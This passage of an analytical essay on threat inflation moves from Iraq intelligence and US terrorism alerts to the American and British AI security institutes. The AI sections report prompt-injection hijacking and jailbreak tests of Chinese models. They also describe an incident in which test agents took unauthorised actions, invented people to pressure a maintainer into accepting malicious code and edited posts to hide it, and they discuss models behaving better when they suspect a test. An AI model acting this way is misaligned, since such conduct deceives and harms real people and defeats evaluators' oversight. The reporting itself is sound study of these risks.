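When inspectors returned in late 2002, they concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The CIA told policymakers that the rocket explanation was likely an Iraqi "cover story". Like Team B before it, the agency treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney replied on television that ElBaradei was wrong. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary,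 had already used the surprise of 1991 to argue that experts could not be trusted to say how close Iraq was to a bomb.

CIA nuclear analysts later told the commission that only a reliable and very well-placed spy could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, which implies that no inspection could have done so.

### The agencies and the leaders

The agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons, but whether they inflated the threat depends on the weapon. Their belief in chemical and biological stockpiles looks mostly like an honest overestimate, stated with far too much confidence. Their treatment of the tubes was worse, because the Energy Department had the right answer in 2001 and a disinterested reader of the technical evidence would probably have accepted it.

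The case against the political leaders is stronger. When they said that Iraq had weapons, they could usually point to the NIE, but they had much less support for saying that Saddam would use them against America or give them to terrorists. The NIE said that he appeared for the moment to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, and the agencies had low confidence in any judgment about whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda. Yet in March 2003 President Bush warned that terrorists armed by Iraq could one day kill "hundreds of thousands of people". Cheney had publicly said that a report of a meeting in Prague between one of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer was "credible", although, according to Kaufmann, the FBI and the CIA had both already concluded that no such meeting took place.

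The Senate committee put off judging such statements until its 2008 report on officials' public statements about Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee found that the intelligence of the time did not support several specific claims about Iraq's weapons. The Senate Democratic Caucus emphasised the committee's finding that statements about a nuclear programme had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed. Democrats had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they held only eight of the committee's seats, and the committee adopted the report by ten votes to five.

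The agencies corrected themselves more slowly than they had over Soviet missiles in 1961. In January 2004 travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons plant, but the CIA did not withdraw his reports until May. By March 2005 its analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

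## US terrorism alerts after 2001

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, US officials needed a way to tell the public how great the danger of another attack was and, eventually, that it had fallen. Nobody could search the United States and report that there were no terrorists, the way the Iraq Survey Group later searched Iraq and reported that the weapons were not there. Officials have tried two public warning systems. Neither has led to an all-clear, although the colour-coded system of 2002 had levels for low danger and its 2011 replacement issued warnings that expired on a fixed date.

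### The five colours

*Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) created the Homeland Security Advisory System six months after the September 11 attacks. The system had five colour-coded levels, each with suggested precautions for federal agencies to take in addition to those for the levels below.

| Colour | Risk of attack | Suggested precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff, rehearse plans, check sites for weak points |
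| Blue | General | Test communications, review emergency procedures |
| Yellow | Significant | Watch critical sites more closely, coordinate plans with neighbouring areas |
| Orange | High | Work with police and armed forces, take extra care at public events, restrict access to threatened sites |
| Red | Severe | Restrict transport, close public buildings, send out specialist teams |

At first, the attorney general set the alert level in consultation with the president's homeland security adviser. By April 2003, the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was setting it. Federal agencies had to follow the level, while states, cities and companies could choose whether to.

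Officials had to consider how credible the information was, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was and how grave the consequences might be. The directive called this a "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation". It gave no probability separating a "general" risk from a "significant" one and no conditions for moving down a level, and it described only the red level as meant to be temporary.

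### Nine years at yellow

The system started at yellow. According to a DHS chronology, officials raised the national level five times, always to orange.

| Raised | Lowered | Days | Main reason for raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | 14 | Possible attacks on the anniversary of 11 September |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | 20 | Reports of al-Qaeda plans against hotels and apartment buildings |
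| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | 30 | Expected retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | 19 | More threat reports before the holidays |

These periods add up to 93 days, less than 3 percent of the system's nine years. The national level stayed at yellow the rest of the time, and officials never lowered it to blue or green.

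The alert level returned to yellow five times, which counts against the idea that security officials never stand down. In four of those cases, officials cited the passing of a date, such as an anniversary, the end of the hajj or a public holiday. This let them lower the alert without proving that the terrorists had gone away, but the general danger of terrorism had no such date.

After January 2004, DHS raised the alert level only for particular industries or places. In August 2004 it raised the level to orange for the financial sector in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. It lowered the level 101 days later, saying that "permanent protective measures" were now in place. It gave much the same reason in 2005 for ending the public transport alert that followed the London bombings. In both cases DHS ended the alert by making the precautions permanent, which may well have been sensible.

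In August 2006, after Britain raised its alert level, DHS set the level at red for flights from Britain and orange for all other commercial flights. The red alert lasted three days. *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), DHS's public page on the threat level, still listed the airlines at orange more than four years later.

The yellow alert level is hard to call false at any point, because a country of 300 million people always faces some risk of attack. Blue, which meant a "general risk", would have been just as accurate in most years. The levels indicated how worried officials were but gave no probability of an attack, so outsiders could not show that yellow had become too high.

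### The 2009 review and the expiry rule

The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) listed vague warnings and the cost of changing alert levels among the system's problems. In 2009 DHS appointed a task force led by Fran Townsend, who had advised President Bush on homeland security, and William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA.

The task force found that the system had "enduring merit" but needed three levels instead of five, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). It described the public as indifferent at best. It also favoured making blue the normal level, according to Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*, which cites the Christian Science Monitor. Extracts published by Security Debrief show that the system had no dedicated staff to manage it in a crisis. Seven years after the alerts began,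 the task force also told DHS to establish criteria for issuing them.

In April 2011, DHS replaced the colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS). It could now issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat or an "imminent" alert for a specific threat about to materialise. Each alert would have an end date, which DHS could extend, for example because of new information or a significant change in the threat (Salisbury University's guide). Officials therefore no longer had to take responsibility for lowering the threat level, because an alert would end unless they renewed it.

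### Bulletins, renewals and gaps

DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* (2019), a web page listing past advisories, shows no alerts of either kind and no advisories from before December 2015. That month, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson added a third category, the "bulletin". ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015), a notice for state drinking-water officials, explains that bulletins were for developments and trends that did not meet the threshold for an alert.

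Bulletins expired too, but DHS kept replacing them. It issued 11 between 16 December 2015 and January 2020, with no gap of more than a day until March 2020. DHS was supposed to extend an alert because something had changed, but it renewed the bulletins in June and November 2016 while reporting that the basic assessment had not changed. The five bulletins issued from November 2017 to July 2019 all had the same summary, which described "a generational fight against terrorists".

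The run of bulletins ended on 18 March 2020, when one about Iran expired and DHS did not replace it. DHS issued the next bulletin in late January 2021. It had not announced that the country was safer, and the gap included 6 January 2021, when a mob stormed the US Capitol.

Regular renewals then resumed. In May 2023, Seldin's *US Issues New Domestic Threat Warning* (2023) reported the eighth bulletin since 2021 and described the country as "stuck" in a heightened threat environment. That bulletin ran until 24 November. OODA Loop's *Summary of Terrorism Threat to the United States (May 2023- November 2023)* (2023), on a security news site, assumed that another would follow. But DHS seems to have issued none for 19 months after the May bulletin expired. DHS issued its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) on 22 June 2025 in response to the conflict with Iran, and it expired three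 months later.

No bulletin was in force when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and DHS did not issue one as the war began. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) notes that a funding lapse had left the NTAS website unattended, but argues that this is a poor excuse. A week later the White House held back a warning that DHS had drafted for local police, according to *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (Jao, Hesson and Bose, 2026). An official told the reporters that the draft was badly written and needed checking for accuracy. In late April, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that there had been no public bulletin for nearly a year, although there had been at least four violent extremist attacks since the war began. They were the opposition party, but if they were right, this looks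 more like threat deflation than inflation. By contrast, officials had raised the alert level to orange just before the Iraq war in March 2003.

On 14 June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the terrorism threat level was "the highest it's ever been". Bernama's *US Homeland Security Chief Says Up To 7 Mln Visitors To Arrive* (2026) reports that he also said that day that DHS saw no specific threats to the football World Cup, which had just begun. Both statements could be true, but nobody could check the first against an official scale, because DHS had abolished its national threat level in 2011. In September a spokesperson still called the threat "heightened". ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary warns foreign terrorist groups continue* (2026) quoted a new federal warning that its reporters had seen, but DHS had apparently still not used its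 public alert system.

### Whether expiry dates changed behaviour

Under the expiry rule, public warnings ended unless officials renewed them, and they lapsed in 2020, 2023 and 2025. Under the old system they would have stayed in place. But DHS still renewed bulletins out of habit for years at a time. It did not present any of the three lapses as a finding that the danger had fallen, so people could learn little about the danger from whether a bulletin was in force.

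The department also lost very little by letting a bulletin lapse, because no budget or legal power depended on it. Much more depends on the expiry date of Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, two days before Mullin's warning. NTD's *Terrorism Threat Level ‘Highest It’s Ever Been’ Amid FISA Lapse* (2026) reports that he used the occasion to urge Congress to renew it. He had other grounds for concern, including the World Cup, and may have been sincere. Still, an expiry date gives officials a reason to stress the danger when a power is up for renewal.

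The lapse of Section 702 did not show that the danger had passed either. *As Threat Level Reaches “Highest It’s Ever Been,” Trump Sidelines Key Counterterror* (Scher, 2026) blames the lapse on President Trump's refusal to renew the law unless Congress linked it to a bill on voting. Expiry dates can end emergency measures for reasons that have nothing to do with the emergency. Anyone who wants to put expiry dates on findings about AI should expect the same.

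### How many terrorists there were

The best-known critics of American counterterrorism spending are John Mueller, a political scientist and Cato Institute fellow, and Mark Stewart, an engineer who studies risk. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) recall that soon after the attacks of 11 September, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the country. Rudy Giuliani, mayor of New York at the time, later said that any security expert would have predicted dozens more such attacks.

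Investigators found far fewer terrorists. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) counts 54 cases in twelve years in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence inside the United States. The attacks killed 19 people. Some plotters wanted to destroy airports or the Brooklyn Bridge but had no means of doing so.

The count of 54 cases leaves out suspects whom prosecutors charged with other offences, such as immigration violations. By one FBI estimate, only a quarter of terrorism cases lead to terrorism charges. Four times as many cases would be 216, and each would need to have involved 23 people to account for 5,000 operatives. Mueller and Stewart add that some of the suspects convicted on minor charges were released after short sentences, and that none of them appears in a later terrorism case.

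The figure of 5,000 may have been an honest overestimate, since al-Qaeda had just shown that it could place 19 hijackers in the country without anyone stopping them. But the flow of information afterwards made it hard for officials to calm down. The FBI followed up more than 5,000 tips a day, or about 1.8 million a year, while the 54 cases average fewer than five a year. Senior officials received a daily spreadsheet of such leads, called the Threat Matrix. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that "you could drive yourself crazy" by believing even half of it. Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer, recalled that the lack of usable intelligence made officials assume the worst, much as it had for Team B.

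### What the new spending would have to prevent

Nineteen deaths in twelve years among about 310 million people is an annual risk of about one in 200 million. Later attacks raised the average to around six deaths a year, or a risk of one in 50 million. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* says that people tend to accept risks below one in a million or one in two million.

Mueller and Stewart estimate that the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism before the September 11 attacks and about $100 billion a year afterwards. The $75 billion increase consists of $50 billion for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local government. It excludes private spending and the time passengers lose in airport queues.

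To work out whether the increase paid for itself, they ask how many attacks there would have to be each year if the country had no counterterrorism measures. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed three people, injured hundreds and shut down much of the city, at a total cost of perhaps $500 million. If the new spending halves the risk of such attacks, it saves $250 million for each one that would otherwise have occurred. At $75 billion a year, the spending breaks even only if there would otherwise be 300 such attacks a year, or nearly one a day.

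The break-even number depends on the size of the attack. It is 30 a year for bombings like those in London in 2005, at an estimated $5 billion each, and three every four years for attacks like those of 11 September, at an estimated $200 billion. Giving more weight to deaths from terrorism, on the grounds that people dread it more than other dangers, would change little. A study for DHS suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual amount, but loss of life makes up only $20 billion of the $200 billion.

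Some counterterrorism measures, such as reinforced cockpit doors, look like good value to them. The FBI's counterterrorism work costs $3 billion a year. It would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 90 percent and there would otherwise be six or seven attacks like the one in Boston each year. That still seems like a lot of attacks, but it is much less implausible than 300.

### Whether quiet shows that the measures work

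Few people may have died because the government spent so much, and Mueller and Stewart accept that more plots would have succeeded without counterterrorism spending. But if officials count every attack as proof that they need more money and every quiet year as proof that the money is working, no outcome could ever show that they are spending too much. Anyone who credits the spending for the low death toll should be able to say what else would be true if it had prevented those deaths.

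Mueller and Stewart assume that older security measures and a more watchful public reduced the risk by 45 percent, and that the new spending reduced it by a further 50 percent. If this means that 95 percent of attacks fail, 300 attempts a year would still have led to 15 successful attacks a year, or 180 bombings like Boston's over twelve years. The country actually suffered about one. The measures would have had to stop 99.97 percent of the 3,600 attempts to leave only one success, so it is much easier to believe that there were few attempts.

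Stopping thousands of attacks should also have left evidence. Officials sometimes hinted at foiled plots that they could not disclose. Dana Priest, a Washington Post reporter, asked them for examples, even in general terms, and got none. Agencies usually publicised their successes, so it would be odd for them to keep only the biggest ones secret.

Deterrence is harder to rule out, because a person who gives up on an attack may leave no evidence. Guards and scanners surely put some people off attacking airports. But shopping centres and commuter trains remained easy to attack, and if there had been many determined terrorists, they would presumably have turned to those instead. The strongest reply may be that American operations abroad left al-Qaeda unable to send more teams. That could largely explain why there were so few attacks, but it would not justify the $75 billion, which was for security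 at home.

### Rare and very large attacks

A better reply to Mueller and Stewart is that twelve years is too short a period to measure the risk of a rare event. If their count had started one day earlier, it would have included the attacks of 11 September, and the average annual risk would have been about one in 1.2 million instead of one in 200 million. The higher risk is roughly the level at which people stop regarding a risk as acceptable. That one day accounts for nearly all the deaths, so an average that excludes it is a poor guide to the risk of another attack on that scale.

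Mueller and Stewart's table also covers even larger attacks, including a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York, which they estimate would cause $5 trillion in losses. Spending that halved the risk of that attack would be worthwhile if terrorists would otherwise succeed once in 33 years. They think the likelihood is very small, but they cannot measure it, and someone who put it at 3 percent a year could use their method to defend the whole budget.

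Anyone who defends homeland security spending by citing the risk of a nuclear attack would still have to show that the spending reduces that risk. Mueller and Stewart point out that most of the money goes to measures against much smaller dangers, such as bombs made by amateurs. Scanning airline passengers does nothing to stop a nuclear weapon in a shipping container.

Mueller and Stewart leave the cost of the wars that followed 11 September out of their main calculation, and say that one could count it either as a loss from the attack or as a cost of counterterrorism. If another such attack would provoke wars and bring the total loss to $3 trillion, the new spending would break even if it halved the risk of an attack that would otherwise come once in 20 years. But most of the damage would come from the government's own reaction, which it could avoid much more cheaply by reacting with restraint.

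Mueller and Stewart's case is therefore strong against the fear of frequent attacks and weaker against the fear of a rare catastrophe. To judge whether the second fear was justified, officials needed at least to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, praised DHS's methods for natural disasters as "near state of the art" but found none of its terrorism methods adequate for making decisions. One DHS scoring system gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still score 80 out of 100.

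## The American and British AI security institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are the best-known public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangers. Both are tiny by the standards of security agencies. One year of the extra US spending on domestic counterterrorism after 2001 would fund CAISI for about 7,500 years. Neither is a regulator, and they test unreleased models by agreement with the companies. Still, if AI became much more dangerous or much safer, these are the public bodies one would expect to notice.

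The institutes measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network, and how well its safeguards work when somebody asks for help with a crime. To find the limit of a model's abilities, they often test it with some of the developer's safety filters switched off.

### Whom they answer to

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It is supposed to be industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. Its 2025 tasks, as listed in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. The same small office therefore examines American models for dangers and promotes American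 AI abroad.

CAISI formally answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but the White House has taken a growing interest. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the job of director within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

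In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials gave a similar account in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics in that article worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

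The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and studies whether they deceive or manipulate people. It also runs a £27 million grant programme for research on making AI systems follow their intended goals.

### How "safety" left the names

Both bodies began as AI safety institutes. Britain renamed its institute first, in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name seems to have mattered less than one might expect. UK AISI's *Blog* has since listed studies of chatbots that flatter their users and of chatbots as a source of political information.

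In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the US institute would keep "safety" in its name and have largely the same responsibilities. But the name Lutnick announced on 3 June left the word out. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", which amounts to accusing his predecessors of threat inflation. He also promised that CAISI, the renamed institute, would make sure commercial AI remained secure.

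By October 2026 the centre had another new name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to the title of its NIST web page. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. All the centre's published evaluations of Chinese models date from when it was called CAISI.

### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year. ABC News, which describes CAISI as "tiny", still gave its budget in November as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. That would put the British budget at around $80 million. The British institute reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers in May 2024 and has taken on much more work since.

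On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate vote. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He proposed an amendment to make it $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman said he too wanted a higher figure and would work on it.

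If CAISI has been exaggerating dangers to win money, it has had very little success. But officials also act on what they hope to get, and a possible tenfold increase in funding could be a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Both institutes have the usual reasons to overstate threats. They are small and could grow, and some of the bills that would give governments emergency powers over AI would also give bodies like them much more to do. Legislators have also made clear which findings they like. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, asks the White House to let CAISI keep publishing and praises its work on security flaws in Chinese models, which Budd says helps American developers "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". An official who wanted support in Congress would therefore have a reason to overstate those flaws.

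The institutes have at least as much reason to understate threats as to inflate them. Lutnick said of AI models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", and in September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". A CAISI report that an American model was too dangerous to release would embarrass both men. British ministers want AI to help the economy grow. Both institutes also depend on the companies, which can choose whether to give them access to a model with its filters off. The British institute has signed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and calls itself a "trusted testing partner" of the developers. Developers might trust a tester less if it often issued alarming reports.

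OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The request is poor evidence that the company wants competent testing, or that it doesn't expect the testing to hurt it.

CAISI's incentives depend on whose model it is testing. The administration promotes American AI, so evidence of danger is useful to it when the model is Chinese and awkward when the model is American. The theory that agencies inflate threats to win budgets doesn't predict this difference. In the Cold War cases, the services at least agreed that the threat was foreign, but with AI the government is promoting a domestic technology that might itself be dangerous. Since the renaming, CAISI's full public evaluations have concentrated on Chinese models.

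### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. CAISI compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. The main results are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test and solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks. One American model also cost 35 percent less to run, on average, for similar performance.

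The security results got more attention. In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent might follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

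Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Four months earlier, he had complained about people who used national security to justify restrictions.

The fiercest critic was Eric Hartford, who develops uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the matter. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He points out that CAISI found no hidden spyware in the models. He also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model at home, which sends nothing. He adds that CAISI used private tests that nobody can check, looked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models.

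The last charge is wrong, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open. Hartford mentions it elsewhere in the essay as an open model that is very easy to trick. He is right that the comparison left out other well-known open models, such as Llama and Mistral. Including them would have helped readers judge how much of DeepSeek's weakness was specific to Chinese models and how much was typical of open models, whose makers often spend less on safety training.

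His point about spyware is correct, but CAISI's published findings don't make the claim he is answering. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested downloaded copies, not DeepSeek's Chinese service. The hijacking results therefore apply to the people Hartford wants to reassure. A model running on a user's own computer may send nothing to Beijing and still hand over the user's passwords by following instructions in a stranger's email.

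Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* defends CAISI's findings by arguing that the weakness is consistent. One DeepSeek model complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article grants that open models protect users from some risks, because users can inspect them and run them on American hardware.

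The measurements look sound, and a disinterested reader could fairly conclude from them that giving a DeepSeek agent access to one's email without extra protection was unwise. The presentation was more selective. In its summary of the hijacking tests, NIST reported that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey hidden instructions, but did not give the rates. If American agents obeyed 1 percent of the time, the DeepSeek rate would be 12 percent, and if they obeyed 5 percent of the time, it would be 60 percent. NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, the month DeepSeek released the model that made it famous. Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" best fits the definition of threat inflation, because it went well beyond tests of three models from one company.

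On capability, though, the evaluation made China look less threatening. Anyone trying to frighten Congress into spending more would have stressed how fast DeepSeek was catching up, but Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI then evaluated several more Chinese models, the last of them jointly with the British institute. If CAISI's staff were set on making these models look bad, one would expect the later findings to be unfavorable, like the first.

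| Published | Model | How it compared | More worrying | Less worrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 model | Heavily censored in Chinese | Relatively uncensored in English; few downloads |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the frontier | Most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested | Well behind the level its developer claimed |
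| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model about 6 months older | Never refused to develop software exploits | No public hijacking attack worked |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 17 steps into a 32-step network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards did not stop offensive use | Never achieved the most serious kind of exploit |

CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7 percent when asked in English, which could give an American reader some reassurance.

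The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reversed one of the findings of 2025. CAISI (2026) reported that the new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven sets of tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more across the seven. An office that wanted only to discourage Americans from using Chinese AI would have had good reason to omit that result. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes it harder to pick tests that suit a conclusion. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, using some tests that the developer could not have trained for.

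CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Chinese company, is the most balanced evaluation. For each topic, it prints the developer's own results, where they exist, beside CAISI's, much as a National Intelligence Estimate records a dissent. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, used the most effective ones for each scenario, and never succeeded. Its own custom attacks did work, but the model resisted them longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop exploits when asked to do so as a technical task.

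The 2025 warning could still have been true, because GLM-5.2 is a different model from a different company. But GLM-5.2's results suggest, as Hartford had argued, that the weakness came from how DeepSeek had trained its models and not from their being Chinese or open. CAISI added the qualification that anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards altogether, which is equally true of American open models. Differences in refusal rates therefore matter less for open models than the 2025 figures of 94 and 8 percent suggested, at least when the user is the criminal. Hijacking is different because the user is the victim and has good reason to leave the safeguards in place.

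The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is a useful check, because British officials have less reason to care how American companies compare with Chinese ones. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models used these flaws to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the testers noted that the network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

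The British institute also measured the gap on its own. It found that recent open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's figures are similar, though in May 2026 it put the usual American lead at roughly eight months and did not say that the lead was shrinking. The two institutes answer to different governments, so their similar results make it less likely that either distorted its figures to please its own.

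By one obvious measure of danger, the ability to build exploits, American models looked worst in these tests. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the Chinese model scored 21 percent of the possible points for building exploits, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. CAISI described this as the Chinese model lagging behind. If the scores had been reversed, CAISI might well have presented them as evidence of a Chinese threat. A fair reply is that the companies put safeguards on the public versions of their models, and outsiders cannot strip these off as they can with an open model. But that reply depends on how well the safeguards work, and finding out would require published tests of American models.

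### The British institute's own incident

The British institute's evaluators ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven AI models, with access to the open internet and the developers' cyber filters off. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving through a network that people use to hide where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within an hour.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

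Agents misbehaved in 8 percent of runs overall. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The institute had also misconfigured some runs, so that the task appeared impossible to solve within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had proper instructions.

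The institute's response to the incident counts against the suspicion that dependence on the companies keeps it quiet. It named both developers and published an account, which Dunton (2026) reported on 6 August in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. It also admitted that its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved, so they underestimated a danger in their own laboratory.

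There are also reasons to suspect exaggeration. The institute wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", a convenient description of an accident that its own set-up had helped to cause. It also saw in the incident "a direction of travel that warrants immediate attention". One cluster of events cannot show a direction, but the institute also had similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, which makes the claim more reasonable. It also gave ample qualifications, saying that the conditions did not reflect how the public uses these models, that it could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, and that it did not know how far the agent understood that its targets were real. A reader who finished the account would have a fair idea of the evidence.

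In October the institute published a second account, after replaying the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less. Newer Claude models, from the same developer, attacked less and said more often that they thought they were being tested.

This makes the fall in measured attacks hard to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of the runs it believes are real and in none of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of runs, evaluators will see attacks in 18 percent of all runs. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 60 percent of runs, they will see attacks in only 8 percent. The measured rate more than halves even though the new model is just as dangerous. Newer Claude models may well have improved, and Anthropic had good reason to work on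 the problem after July. But evaluators can't count the whole fall as improvement until they know how much of it comes from models suspecting a test.

### How readily they publish good news

The British institute does publish findings of reduced or limited danger, including the October result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case of any of four leading models sabotaging safety research when used as coding assistants. The institute has also reported that removing dangerous material from a biological model's training data works well as a safeguard, though further training may undo it.

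It gives reassuring findings less prominence than alarming ones. In September 2026, its headline said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", and the text below explained that the model did so more often than its predecessors. Four weeks later, a post called "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" reported that newer Claude models attacked less, but its one-line summary mentions only the attack by Mythos 5. The sabotage result appeared under a title that doesn't mention it.

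This bias is mild and probably innocent. Most scientists find it easier to write up an effect than the lack of one, and people who look for dangers naturally lead with the ones they find. Much of the institute's bad news also reflects a real trend. Models have become better at hacking, so no honest measurement of their skills could have shown a decline.

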